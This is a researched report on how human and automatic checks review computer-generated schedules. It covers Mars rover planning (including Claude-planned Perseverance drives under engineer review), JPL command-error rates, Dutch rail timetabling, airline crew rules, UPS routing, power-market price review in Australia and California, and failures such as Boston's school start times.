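The mission returned to its old planning method only for planned interruptions, such as when the Sun came between Earth and Mars, and for a software update. Between October 2023 and March 2025, staff filed 159 anomaly reports, 25 of them connected with the new system. Most of the problems with the new system were found on the ground. Six reports involved activities that failed, about half of them because of heating problems. In another case, the rover rejected a plan after an unusual way of activating it exposed a software flaw.

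If each of the 656 days counts as an independent test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5% a day for failures serious enough to force a return to the old method. At that rate, there would be one or two such failures a year. The record does not show how often the planner produced a safe but poor schedule, because a poor schedule would not force a return to the old method and might not lead to an anomaly report.

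Some evidence suggests that the schedules were useful as well as safe. Scientists can mark activities as optional, so that the rover carries them out only if it has time and energy left. In an informal analysis of more than 300 days, Chien found that 96% of optional activities succeeded, adding about 7.7% to the number of activities people had directly requested. This does not show how many more a better planner could have fitted in.

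Engineers can find out why the planner moved or dropped an activity, but usually only after the rover has acted. The rover saves a summary of each schedule, including the starting conditions, and engineers can run the same scheduling code on Earth from those conditions to see every step the planner took.

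## How space missions approve a plan each day

People on Earth made a new plan every Martian day for each of the twin rovers that landed on Mars in 2004, Spirit and Opportunity, and approved it before sending any commands. Neither rover had an onboard planner like Perseverance's. The team's planning tool, MAPGEN, could write the whole plan by itself, but they rarely used it that way. They preferred *mixed-initiative planning*, in which a person and a program build the plan together, step by step.

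### One day with MAPGEN

Work began when the previous day's data arrived. Engineers and scientists used the data to assess the rover's condition and surroundings, and the scientists then decided what to observe next. At this stage they had only a rough idea of how much energy and time would be available. Bresina and colleagues explain that the mission therefore encouraged scientists to request more observations than would fit, so that the final plan would leave no energy or time unused.

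A specialist called the Tactical Activity Planner combined these requests with the engineers' own, such as a test of a rover heater, and used MAPGEN to turn the list into a timed plan. About 150 scientists worked around the clock in the first few months, according to a NASA release published by SpaceNews, so the specialist had to answer to many people when a request didn't fit.

MAPGEN enforced the rules while the specialist worked. *MAPGEN*, by Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, gives the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. An older tool would let a user move the picture to 11:00 and then show a warning, whereas MAPGEN would not let the user drag it past 10:30.

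Some rules applied every day, such as the rule that the rover's computer had to be on during any drive. Others applied to a single plan, such as a 13:30 deadline for finishing the drive to a particular rock. Staff entered the single-plan rules in a separate editor because the main planning screen had no convenient way to add them.

When the specialist asked MAPGEN to add activities, it searched for places to put them. It limited the search effort for each activity according to the activity's priority, and left the activity out if the search exceeded that limit. This kept the tool fast enough to use, but a rejected activity might still have fitted, so a rejection, unlike an unsolvability certificate, did not prove that the request was impossible.

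MAPGEN still used the older planning tool APGEN to display the plan and to calculate its effect on the rover's resources by simulating it from start to finish. The specialist then presented the complete plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, if all went well, accepted it with at most minor changes. The specialist had to understand the plan well enough to defend it and sign off on it.

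### Moving an activity without breaking the plan

People often wanted to change when an activity happened. MAPGEN could allow this safely because it used *flexible plans*, which keep a range of possible times for each activity. The screen showed one time from each range.

Suppose the plan for the small invented rover from earlier also includes a five-minute picture of the sky, which the planner has placed after the other images. The relay pass must start at 14:00. Counting back from then gives the latest start times: 13:55 for the sky picture, 13:40 for the images, 12:40 for the drive and 12:10 for the preheating. Counting forward from noon gives the earliest start times.

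| Activity | Length (minutes) | Start shown | Possible starts | Start after the drive moves to 12:38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preheat motors | 30 | 12:00 | 12:00–12:10 | 12:00 |
| Drive | 60 | 12:30 | 12:30–12:40 | 12:38 |
| Take images | 15 | 13:35 | 13:30–13:40 | 13:38 |
| Sky picture | 5 | 13:50 | 13:45–13:55 | 13:53 |
| Relay pass | 10 | 14:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 |

If the specialist drags the drive to 12:38, it ends at 13:38, so the images and the sky picture must each start three minutes later. The preheating can stay where it is. MAPGEN made the smallest changes needed to make the plan valid again, to avoid rearranging the rest of people's work. If the specialist tries to drag the drive to 13:00, it stops at 12:40. Bresina and colleagues call this a *constrained move*. Every time within an activity's range belongs to at least one valid timetable, so a constrained move can't break a timing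 rule.

A constrained move also keeps the activities in their existing order, even where the planner chose that order arbitrarily. Dragging the sky picture earlier also pushes the images earlier, until they reach the end of the drive and the sky picture can go no earlier than 13:45. To put it before the images, the specialist would use a *super-move*, which temporarily drops such arbitrary choices. MAPGEN takes the activity out of the plan and looks for the valid place closest to where the specialist dropped it. Here, it could put the sky picture at 13:30 and leave the images at 13:35. If it found no valid place, it would leave the plan unchanged.

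Both moves keep the plan within its timing rules, but a moved activity could still draw too much power at its new time, so someone would have to check the energy forecast again.

Strict enforcement also caused problems when users wanted to break a rule temporarily while rearranging a plan, because MAPGEN did not let them. Its developers designed a way to switch rules off and on again but never had the chance to build it.

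### Why people rarely used "plan all"

MAPGEN offered three levels of automation. "Plan all" filled the whole day. "Plan selected goals" added a few chosen requests to the existing plan, and "place selected goals" put a single activity as close as possible to a time the user picked.

Bresina and colleagues report that people rarely used "plan all", even though its plans included a near-optimal number of observations, for two reasons. The plans often did not reflect preferences missing from the model, such as which observations the scientists would least mind losing. They also had no structure a person could readily follow, so the specialist could not explain them at the approval meeting. Early user tests had already shown that specialists found a complete automatic plan too difficult to analyse in the time they had.

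Specialists usually added a few requests at a time instead. They could understand and adjust each addition before making the next, and they almost always had a usable plan if time ran out. When someone at the meeting asked why an observation came after the drive, the specialist had probably seen it being placed there.

Bresina and colleagues, who developed MAPGEN, observed that repeated small additions led to a result similar to that of "plan all", which suggests that working this way lost little science. But they give no measurements, such as how often people used each command or how many observations or mistakes each kind of plan contained.

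It is also hard to tell which of the two reasons mattered more. A better objective might have made "plan all" popular if the main trouble was missing preferences, but it would have helped much less if people could not defend a plan they had not watched take shape. The early user tests point towards the second reason, since they concerned how hard the plans were to analyse.

Better explanations might have helped too. Bresina and colleagues say their clearest lesson was the need for explanations, especially when the planner could not insert or move an activity. The developers later found ways to shorten MAPGEN's long lists of conflicting constraints about tenfold, but someone in a hurry could still have dozens of items to read. Crosscheck, a later tool for Perseverance, is also meant to explain why a planner left an activity out.

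Mission staff estimated that MAPGEN increased the amount of science by 20% to 40%, according to the release in SpaceNews, but the release describes no comparison with days planned without the tool. The evidence that people found MAPGEN useful is firmer. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that staff were still using it every day after more than two years, and that lessons from it influenced the design of a planning system for the next rover mission.

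### From the approved plan to commands

After the approval meeting, the Mars team still had to translate the plan into sequences of low-level commands, because a rover cannot directly carry out an entry such as "drive to the rock". The team also had to validate those sequences before sending them. A correct plan can produce an incorrect sequence if, for example, someone enters the wrong angle for a turn.

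One way to catch such mistakes is to predict what the commands will do and then check the prediction. Tech Briefs describes a script for GRAIL, a NASA mission that mapped the Moon's gravity. Simulation software listed the events that a command sequence should cause, and the script ran dozens of checks on the list, looking for incorrect commands, commands in the wrong order and breaches of flight rules. Staff could run it immediately after the simulation, before anyone did further work on a faulty sequence.

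Teams can also run commands on the ground with the real flight software or a copy of the spacecraft's hardware. *Command Errors*, developer documentation, explains that whoever wrote a command file can then check whether the results match what they intended. If the simulation produces data in the same form as the spacecraft's own reports, they can also practise the review they will do after the real event. The documentation suggests lighter checks for files that a team can prove are low-risk, which leaves more time for the dangerous ones.

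### How often the commands are wrong

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the Mars rovers, has studied its command errors for decades. According to *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013), JPL's definition includes mistakes in a file, mistakes in preparing or delivering it, and failures to send a file that the spacecraft needed. These count as errors even if they do no harm, so the error rate will be higher than the rate of damage.

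Some of JPL's older figures are a poor measure of how often commands were wrong. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* covers 1,580 anomaly reports from the Voyager and Magellan missions between 1977 and 1991, and classifies 38% of the errors as human. To calculate an error rate for commands, we would need the number of commands the teams sent, and the reports also cover problems unrelated to commands.

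Meshkat's *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors* gives the most specific rates. For one project, the probability of a command error averaged 1.65%. It was 1.84% early in the mission or during critical events, and 0.78% during the quiet cruise phase. Meshkat calculated these figures with a model, not by counting faulty files. The model combines the probabilities of causes such as inexperienced staff, poor communication and inadequate simulations.

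Meshkat also built a simpler tool for judging whether a team's record is unusual. It treats every file as a separate trial that might go wrong, and raises the risk by 50% in months with unfamiliar operations. For example, a quiet mission that sends ten files a month, each with a 0.78% chance of an error, has a 63% chance of going six months without one. A busy mission that sends 30 files a month, each with a 1.84% chance of an error, has only about a 4% chance. The quiet team may look much more careful, but most of the difference comes from sending fewer files. Meshkat warned one project that sending few files might explain its recent run without errors.

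In Meshkat's mission data, as opposed to the model, months with more files or less familiar operations tended to have more errors. The correlation with monthly errors was 0.57 for the number of files and 0.53 for unfamiliarity, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but only 0.31 for the number of individual commands. Together, the number of files and unfamiliarity accounted for about 40% of the variation in errors. Their effects are hard to separate because teams tended to send more files when they were doing something new.

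There is less evidence about what reduces errors. After command problems on four missions, including Mars Global Surveyor and Mars Odyssey, JPL reviewed its whole process and adopted nine recommendations. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) reports that later missions had a lower error rate, and that the two most important recommendations were to give each command a unique, clear name and to train flight teams regularly. The summary gives no figures for the decrease, and later missions may have differed in other ways.

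Ten years later, Meshkat said that JPL had known its error rates but could not quantify the effect of different remedies, according to NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015). Of the technical factors in Meshkat's model, making procedures more useful to the people who follow them had the greatest potential for improvement. That result is also a calculation, so a team would have to change its procedures and count the errors to confirm it.

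### The Mars drives planned by Claude

In December 2025, JPL had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, choose the *waypoints* for two Perseverance drives, and used many of the same safeguards on its plan. Waypoints are the places along a route where the rover takes up new instructions. Drivers on Earth normally choose them, and the rover's navigation program, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints.

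JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model, Claude, used high-resolution orbital images and slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then produced a continuous path with waypoints. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers also gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised it, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

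The engineers then ran the commands through a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of this rover. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are measurements a spacecraft reports about itself. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's position and predicted hazards along the route.

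The number of variables shows how much of the rover's behaviour the engineers simulated, but not how accurately they simulated the ground. The simulated rover will cross soft sand without trouble if its map shows firm ground there. Some hazards are invisible even from close up. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* describes how the rover's wheels had earlier jammed against rocks that were mostly buried.

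The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and, according to Anthropic, made only minor changes. In the one example Anthropic gives, the route went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not received, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had.

JPL's account gives a somewhat different impression. It says the AI used the same images and data as human planners and created the route without their input. Anthropic's more specific example shows that the drivers had extra pictures and used them to change the plan. A reviewer who had only the orbital pictures Claude used might not have made that change.

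Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Both distances were good but not unusual. Verma and colleagues report that 143 earlier drives with AutoNav averaged 130 metres a day, with a standard deviation of 81 metres, so the two drives were about 1 and 1.4 standard deviations above average. On 35 drives through especially difficult terrain in 2024, the rover averaged only 43 metres a day, because AutoNav could not find a way through and the team drove only as far as people could safely see. Comparing Claude's drives with those 35 would be misleading unless the terrain was similar.

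The two drives show that a language model can produce a usable route on Mars when engineers supply the right information, simulate the commands and correct the result. They are very little evidence of how often such routes would fail. With no failures in two drives, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 78%. A system that failed on one drive in five would have a 64% chance of completing both.

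The drives also do not show how good Claude's waypoints were by themselves, because the drivers had corrected the route and AutoNav may have steered around hazards that the waypoints missed. A fairer test would have Claude and human drivers separately plan many of the same routes. Reviewers who did not know who had planned each route could then record the corrections it needed.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve the time needed to plan a route. Neither account includes measured planning times or makes clear whether the estimate covers the time people spend preparing the information and reviewing the result. If the review takes as long as planning a route by hand, using Claude may save little time.

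AI route planning does not seem to have become routine since then. In October 2026, Perseverance broke the record for the longest distance driven on another world, at just over 45 kilometres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) credits much of this to AutoNav, which assessed the terrain for more than 90% of the distance. But it says rover planners on Earth still choose the waypoints. There appear to be no public reports of further AI-planned drives in 2026.

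## How airlines, railways, power markets and parcel carriers check their schedules

A rover team can meet to discuss each day's plan. Airlines, railways, power markets and parcel carriers have different amounts of time to check their computer-generated plans, from a few minutes for a power dispatch to years for a national railway timetable. The less time they have, the more they rely on programs to check everything, with people looking only at what seems wrong.

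### The Dutch railway timetable of 2006

In December 2006, Netherlands Railways replaced a timetable whose basic structure dated from 1970. *The New Dutch Timetable* (Kroon, Huisman and colleagues, 2009) describes how the company and its academic partners built the new one from scratch for about 5,500 trains a day.

The timetable repeats every hour, so planners only have to choose a minute past the hour for each arrival and departure. Most rules then limit the difference between two such minutes. Suppose two trains must enter the same stretch of track at least three minutes apart. If they enter it at *a* and *b* minutes past the hour, the rule is

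3 ≤ (b − a) mod 60 ≤ 57,

where "mod 60" means counting around the clock face. Trains at 58 and 01 minutes past the hour are three minutes apart and pass. Trains at 58 and 00 are only two minutes apart and fail. A program can check a finished timetable with one subtraction per rule, but the search for one has to settle which train goes first for every pair that shares a track.

A solver called CADANS searched for a timetable that met all the rules. When none existed, it identified conflicting rules, and planners decided which to relax. CADANS represented stations only roughly, so another program tested whether each train could reach a free platform without blocking the others. The team also simulated timetables with small random delays to see how much one late train would delay others.

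The programs produced several complete timetables so that managers could compare them before choosing one. The whole country then switched to the new timetable on a single day. A national hourly timetable can hardly be tried in one province first, so the simulations had to replace a trial.

The share of trains arriving within three minutes of schedule rose from 84.8% in 2006 to 87.0% in 2007, and Kroon and colleagues estimated the extra annual profit at €40 million. They had built or used the system themselves, and milder weather or fewer engineering works could explain part of a single year's improvement in punctuality.

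### The rules behind a crew pairing

Airlines make new crew plans every month. The solver may evaluate millions of possible pairings, and each one has to obey duty-time law and the airline's union contracts. Airlines usually check pairings with a *rule engine*, a program that determines whether a pairing is legal. The solver calls it while building the plan, and staff can use the same engine when they change the plan by hand.

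US law gives a good idea of why people need the help. Part 117 of the federal aviation regulations limits the time from when a pilot reports for duty until the last aircraft of the day parks. The limit depends on the hour the pilot starts and the number of flights. For an ordinary two-pilot crew, part of the table reads:

| Pilot reports for duty | Limit with two flights | Limit with four flights |
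|---|---|---|
| 06:00–06:59 | 13 hours | 12 hours |
| 07:00–11:59 | 14 hours | 13 hours |

Suppose a pilot reports at 06:45, makes four flights and parks at 19:00. The duty lasts 12 hours 15 minutes, which is 15 minutes over the limit. If the first flight leaves late enough for the pilot to report at 07:00, the duty falls to 12 hours and the limit rises to 13, so the pairing becomes legal. The engine also has to check flying hours, rest before duty, and totals over several weeks. If a union contract sets a stricter limit on any of these, that limit applies.

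These rules change whenever a regulator amends the law or a union signs a new contract, so airlines want to edit them without altering the solver. *Airline Crew Rostering* (Kohl and Karisch, 2004) describes a system from the Swedish company Carmen Systems that kept the rules in a separate language, Rave. An airline's staff could maintain the rules while Carmen maintained the solver.

This division of work lets people who know the contract write the rules, but it also makes them responsible for a kind of programming. If someone enters a 10-hour rest where the contract requires 11, the engine will approve pairings that break the contract. One way to find such mistakes is to run last month's roster through the new rules and check each result that changed, which should be explained by a changed clause. Kohl and Karisch worked for the company that sold the system, and their account is much better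 evidence of how a rule engine works than of how often its rules are wrong. A plan can also be legal but impossible for staff to repair after a storm, as Southwest Airlines found in December 2022.

### Delivery routes that drivers could follow

The American parcel carrier UPS has only a few hours each morning between learning which parcels a van will carry and sending the van out. Its planning software, ORION, sets the order of stops for about 55,000 drivers. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes its development.

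UPS drivers found many of the solver's early routes unworkable, partly because of errors in the maps. An error that hardly matters to most motorists can matter a great deal to a driver making more than a hundred stops. If a map places a warehouse's entrance on the wrong street, for example, the solver will send the van to that street, where the driver can't get in. UPS had to correct its map data before it could judge the solver fairly.

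The routes could also change too much from one day to the next. Drivers knew when a shop opened and where to park, and customers expected them at about the same time each day. Reordering the whole day to save a mile lost the benefit of that familiarity, so UPS added rules that kept routes fairly consistent.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the planner adds a tenth of a mile to a route's score for every stop that moves from its usual place in the order:

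| Route | Miles | Stops moved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 102 | 0 | 102.0 |
| Shortest possible | 96 | 60 | 102.0 |
| Compromise | 98 | 8 | 98.8 |

The compromise gives up two miles and keeps most of the driver's usual day. It is also easier to check, because the driver can concentrate on eight changes.

Unlike the Dutch railway, UPS could try the planner at a few sites before introducing it elsewhere. The company spent more than $295 million building and deploying ORION and expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year. Those estimates and the rest of the published account come from UPS's own staff.

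### A new power dispatch every five minutes

In power markets, no one has time to read a plan before it takes effect. In eastern and southern Australia, a solver sets the output of power stations every five minutes and also determines the price. The Australian Energy Regulator's ruling *Determination and reasons* (2023) explains that the solver uses the cheapest available supply that will meet expected demand within the grid's limits.

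Some of those limits concern failures that have not happened. Suppose a city needs 150 megawatts, and two lines that can each carry 100 megawatts connect it to a distant plant. If the plant supplies all the power, each line carries 75 megawatts and neither is overloaded. But if one line fails, the other has to carry all 150 and is overloaded.

Grid operators look for such cases by calculating the flows after each failure on a list of *contingencies*. Including limits to prevent every possible overload would make the original problem enormous, so operators commonly solve it without most of them, test the result, add the limits it breaks, and solve again. Here they add a limit of 100 megawatts on the two lines together. The solver then takes 100 megawatts from the distant plant and 50 from a city plant that charges $60. One more megawatt for the city would have to come from the city plant,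 so the city's price rises from $20 to $60.

The test depends on an accurate list of contingencies. If someone wrongly adds the failure of a line that is already out of service, the solver may protect the grid against an impossible event, and customers will see high prices from congestion that does not exist. The dispatch is still safe, so a check for overloads will not reveal the mistake.

### How Australia decides which results a person should see

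Australia's market operator, AEMO, uses an automatic filter and a human reviewer to handle wrong inputs. Its predecessor, NEMMCO, proposed this because software had great difficulty telling incorrect results from unusual but correct ones. NEMMCO believed its control-room staff could normally do so quickly and reliably.

The AEMC, which makes the market's rules, says the proposed filter would test the solver's outputs and then give staff up to 30 minutes to establish that an input was plainly wrong. Under the proposal, companies' own bids could not count as wrong inputs, so a generator could not escape a bad bid by calling it a mistake.

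AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2023) gives the test in full. Let P be a region's price now and P′ its price five minutes earlier, in dollars per megawatt-hour. Let m be the smaller of the two, ignoring minus signs. In every region except Tasmania, the price has changed suspiciously if

m > 20 and |P − P′| / m > 3, or m ≤ 20 and |P − P′| > 60.

For Tasmania, the thresholds are 4 and 80 instead of 3 and 60. The second half of the rule prevents a move from $1 to $5 from counting as a fourfold jump. The test flags an interval only if the planned flow on a link to another region also changes by more than a set number of megawatts, except that a large enough price change is sufficient when a region is cut off from the others.

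Two intervals from Queensland in 2021 show the test at work:

| | 24 January, 16:35 | 28 March, 07:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Price before and after | $426.96, then $2,173.06 | $0.00, then −$72.03 |
| Price test | 1,746.10 ÷ 426.96 = 4.1, above 3 | Change of 72.03, above 60 |
| Change in planned flow | 454 MW, above 240 | 81 MW, above 80 |
| Cause | Live measurements from the grid were lost | The solver was choosing wasteful flows |

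The test flagged both intervals, but only the January one contained a wrong input. The March result was correct, though it looks strange. When the price is negative, the market in effect pays to get rid of electricity, so the solver can improve its score by sending power along routes that lose more of it as heat. On one small link, this made the planned flow swing back and forth.

When the test flags an interval, a public notice marks its price as provisional. If staff find a wrong input, they replace the price with the one from the most recent interval not under review. If they reach no decision within 30 minutes, the original price stands, even if they were too busy to check it. The power stations have already followed the dispatch by then, so the review can correct only what people pay.

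UPS's consistency rule and this test both compare the new plan with the previous one. UPS's planner is designed to avoid large changes, whereas the Australian test allows them but flags them for a person to explain.

### What the flags found

The test produces very few useful alarms. It flagged 376 intervals in 2020, and none contained a wrong input, according to AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Dispatch Intervals Subject to Review* (2021). Companies changing their bids caused 150 of the alarms on the Heywood link, and negative prices caused another 113 on Terranora, the small link in the March example.

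For the following year, AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Trading Intervals Subject to Review* (2022) reports 616 flagged intervals, or about one in every 170. Five contained a wrong input. Staff caught two of these, both on 17 June, and wrongly accepted the other three:

- In two intervals on 24 January, including the one in the table, the solver had worked from incomplete measurements.
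- In one interval on 27 January, someone had inadvertently disabled a protection system on the cable between Tasmania and the mainland.

Five cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but they don't support NEMMCO's confidence that staff could easily spot the errors. The alarms gave staff little practice at this, because only five of the 616 prices flagged in 2021 were wrong. Staff judged 613 of the flagged prices correctly, two more than if they had accepted every one without looking.

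Requiring two signs of trouble reduces false alarms, but it also means the test can miss a very strange result that shows only one. On 27 January, it flagged the Tasmanian interval ending at 14:15, when the price jumped from $33.70 to $1,278.65. The next interval does not appear among those it flagged, although the solver's raw price, which includes the penalty for breaking constraints, reached $1,858,357.91. (The market caps the price it publishes.) The cable's planned flow had changed by only 78 megawatts, and a flag requires 190.

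The scheme's rules originally required that a majority of flagged intervals prove worth flagging. AEMC (2009) removed that standard, and no company objected. The intervals flagged in 2020 would have fallen far short of it.

In July 2022, AEMO raised the flow threshold for Terranora from 80 to 100 megawatts and the one for Heywood from 150 to 300. It argued that the changes were unlikely to hide real errors, partly because the old Heywood threshold was set before the link's capacity increased. The errors of January 2021 provide a small check on that argument. At 16:45 on 24 January, the flow on Heywood had changed by 252 megawatts, which is below the new threshold, but the flow between Queensland and New South Wales had changed by 783 megawatts, so the test would still have flagged the interval.

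### Errors the test was not looking for

Australia's market operator, AEMO, also uses its solver to buy reserves, which power stations hold ready to correct the grid's frequency within seconds or minutes. Until late 2023, the automatic test did not cover reserves. AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying FCAS pricing errors* (2023) describes two errors from 2022 that the test therefore could not have detected.

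On 6 April, a wrong configuration file set Tasmania's requirement for certain reserves at more than 50,000 megawatts. Five minutes earlier, Tasmania had needed none of its own. The solver bought everything on offer, about 1,056 megawatts of one service and 129 of another, at $6,411.50. On 10 August, a faulty calculation in the dispatch software inflated the requirements for 13 intervals in a row, and prices rose to or near the cap of $15,500.

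To choose a threshold for reserves, AEMO looked back over five years. The largest requirement had exceeded 720 megawatts in every interval with a wrong input and stayed below 480 megawatts in all the others. In December 2023, AEMO adopted a threshold between those levels, 500 megawatts.

In 2026, correct reserve requirements exceeded the 500-megawatt threshold for long periods. Reserves have to cover the largest single loss a region might suffer, and while several lines in northern New South Wales were out of service, that could be the loss of an entire link to another region. AEMO's *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in the Automated Procedures* (2026) reports that the market had received 6,650 automatic notices by 7 April, nearly 70 a day. After strong complaints, AEMO raised the threshold to 1,000 megawatts on 28 April.

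The higher threshold would have weakened the response to the error of August 2022. The largest requirements in the first two of the 13 intervals were 846 and 932 megawatts, so the test for reserves would have missed those two and flagged the other eleven. Staff replace a rejected price with the price from the last interval not under review. Unless the test of energy prices had caught what the reserve test missed, they could have recognised the error, rejected the prices and replaced them with equally bad ones.

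Thresholds like these need regular review because the grid keeps changing. AEMO's *Effectiveness of MII Procedures* lists a published review for every year since 2011. AEMO's *Amendment of trigger thresholds in automated procedures consultation* (2026) covers a wider revision that ended in September 2026. Its proposals included temporary thresholds for abnormal conditions, which address the problems of that April more directly than a single permanent threshold can.

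In Western Australia's separate market, AEMO concentrates its checks before the solver runs. Its draft *WEM Procedure Identification of Affected Dispatch Intervals* (2023) explains that staff and software look for bad data while preparing the inputs and use another source where they can. If essential data are missing and no substitute exists, AEMO does not run the solver. AEMO could not think of any check to make in the 30 minutes after a run that it would not already have made beforehand. This approach keeps known kinds of bad data from affecting the dispatch, but it cannot catch a fault inside the solver, like the one of August 2022, because that arises after the inputs have been checked.

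### California's corrections

California's grid operator, CAISO, monitors the results of every market run and tries to correct errors before publishing prices, according to its *Market Validation and Price Correction* (2026). After publication, it has until the end of the third business day to correct prices set a day ahead, and until the end of the fifth business day for prices set on the day. It may make a correction if the data, hardware or software failed, or if a result breaks the market's rules.

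CAISO must use the first of three methods that is practicable:

1. It recalculates only the wrong prices, if this affects no others.
2. It recalculates the whole interval with corrected inputs.
3. It copies prices from a valid interval in which conditions were similar.

Australia's power market always copies the price from an earlier interval, without trying another method first. This takes seconds and leaves nothing to dispute, but the copied price may be a poor match if demand has really changed.

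CAISO publishes a weekly report of the prices it corrected and why. Its *Price Correction Report* (2023) for one week in May lists 516 corrections made by recalculating selected prices, and the early entries were all due to data errors. A single error can affect prices at thousands of points. In February 2024, a data error in the way the market applied its contingencies produced false congestion, and CAISO's *Price Correction Report* (2024) shows corrections at 10,033 pricing points for one 15-minute interval. An error in one transfer limit affected up to 12,730 points at a time, according to CAISO's *Price Correction Report* (2023) for a later week in May 2023.

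The causes have changed little since:

| Date of prices | Cause |
|---|---|
| 23–24 June 2025 | Wrongly applied contingency |
| 16 January 2026 | Missing data on default bids, which affected the whole system for half an hour |
| 28 February 2026 | Software defect, for one hour |
| 8, 9, 10 and 13 July 2026 | Software defect affecting two network limits |
| 29 July 2026 | Missing bids from financial traders |

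These entries come from the minutes of CAISO's regular calls with market participants, *Market Update Call Meeting Minutes* (2025, and February, March, July and August 2026). Some corrections continue for months because nobody has repaired the underlying fault. At one place on the network, staff often corrected prices during 2023, until a software change in January 2024 made this unnecessary, according to the May 2025 minutes. The number of corrections is therefore a poor count of separate errors, and it excludes errors nobody noticed.

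CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) reports two of those. On 7 July 2025, the software assigned a network limit to the wrong area and, as a result, overcharged some trades across the market's border in three hours of the day. CAISO discovered this after the correction period had ended, so the charges stand.

The other error lasted from March 2021 to September 2025. When few companies can relieve congestion on a line, the market software limits what they may charge. In the last two five-minute intervals of each hour, a fault made the software treat some lines as less competitive than they were, so it may have limited offers that it should have left alone. CAISO considers the potential effect small. Slightly low prices for ten minutes an hour would not look alarming, and comparing each interval with the one before would probably not expose the fault, but the pattern repeated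 at the same time every hour. CAISO's *Market Update Call Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that a market participant asked about this "strange pattern" on a call in September 2025, and that CAISO replied it was already working on the fault with its software supplier. Regardless of who noticed first, publishing detailed results had allowed outsiders with money at stake to check them.

CAISO has also reduced the number of exceptions that staff must handle. It used to exclude a power station whose data made the real-time scheduling problem impossible to solve. Since November 2025, its software has instead found the constraint that cannot be met, relaxed it just enough to solve the problem, and scheduled every station. CAISO counted six market failures that this had avoided by January, but acknowledged that a station may occasionally receive an instruction it cannot follow.

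Changing the software is also risky, and a market that runs as one system cannot easily do what UPS did and try a new version at a few sites. CAISO (2026) recorded 20 disruptions to its markets in February 2026, nine of them on one day when it installed a software patch.

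## Schedules that passed their checks and failed

Power markets can usually repair a bad result afterwards by changing what people pay. Three other failures were harder to undo: Boston's plan for new school start times in 2017, the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022, and the British rail timetable of May 2018. According to the records, these failures were due more to a missing objective in Boston, out-of-date information at Southwest and lost review time in Britain than to software.

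### Boston's school start times

School start times affect bus costs because one bus can serve several schools in a morning. Suppose a district has a high school and two elementary schools, and each needs ten buses for an hour. If the schools start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses can serve all three. If they all start at 8:30, the district needs 30.

Suppose the high school starts at 7:30 and the district wants to move it to 8:30 so that teenagers can sleep longer. The district can pay for ten more buses, or it can move the 8:30 elementary school to 7:30. A solver that optimizes only for low bus costs and a later high school start will move the elementary school. If a bus costs $100,000 a year, this saves $1 million. But the younger children now finish an hour earlier. If 400 families each need an extra hour of childcare at $15 on 180 school days, they pay a total of $1.08 million,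 more than the district saved.

*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes how the school district held a national competition for better bus routes and new start times. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Its algorithm assigns students to stops, combines the stops into routes and assigns a vehicle to each route. The district first used it in the summer of 2017 and cut its bus fleet by 7%.

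In December 2017, the district announced new start times for most of its schools, chosen with the help of the team's software. High schools would generally start later and many elementary schools earlier, some as early as 7:15. Parents objected that the new hours clashed with their jobs and would leave them looking for afternoon childcare. The district withdrew the plan before the end of the month.

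Dimitris Bertsimas, the MIT professor on the design team, defended the work, telling the education news site K-12 Dive that it is "hard to see the big picture" when a change harms your own children. His point is reasonable, because a schedule can help most families and still provoke fierce opposition from the rest, and families who would have gained had less reason to protest. But the big picture also includes childcare and working hours, which the objective either left out or gave too little weight. UPS, by contrast, had added rules to ORION that discouraged large changes to a driver's usual route.

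Boston had settled three of the four questions about its plan, but not whether people wanted it. Parents answered that question as soon as the district published the schedule, because each could check their own school's entry and knew how it would affect their day. No official could have reviewed the plan so thoroughly. The parents' review came in time to prevent the change, but only after the district had publicly committed to it.

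The district rejected the schedule but used the routing algorithm for at least two years, and K-12 Dive reports that the MIT team continued to work with the district. Most of the praise for the project comes from people with an interest in it. INFORMS, the professional society that shortlisted the team for a prize, published *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, which calls the work a "blueprint" for public policy and mentions that a company Bertsimas started was in talks with almost 30 other districts.

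### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights between 21 and 31 December 2022, affecting more than 2 million customers, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown*. Muntean and Isidore (2023) report in *Southwest hit by record $140M fine for holiday service meltdown in 2022* that this was nearly half of its schedule. The fullest explanations are in the testimony that its chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), and the president of its pilots' union, Murray (2023), each submitted to the US Senate under the title *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*.

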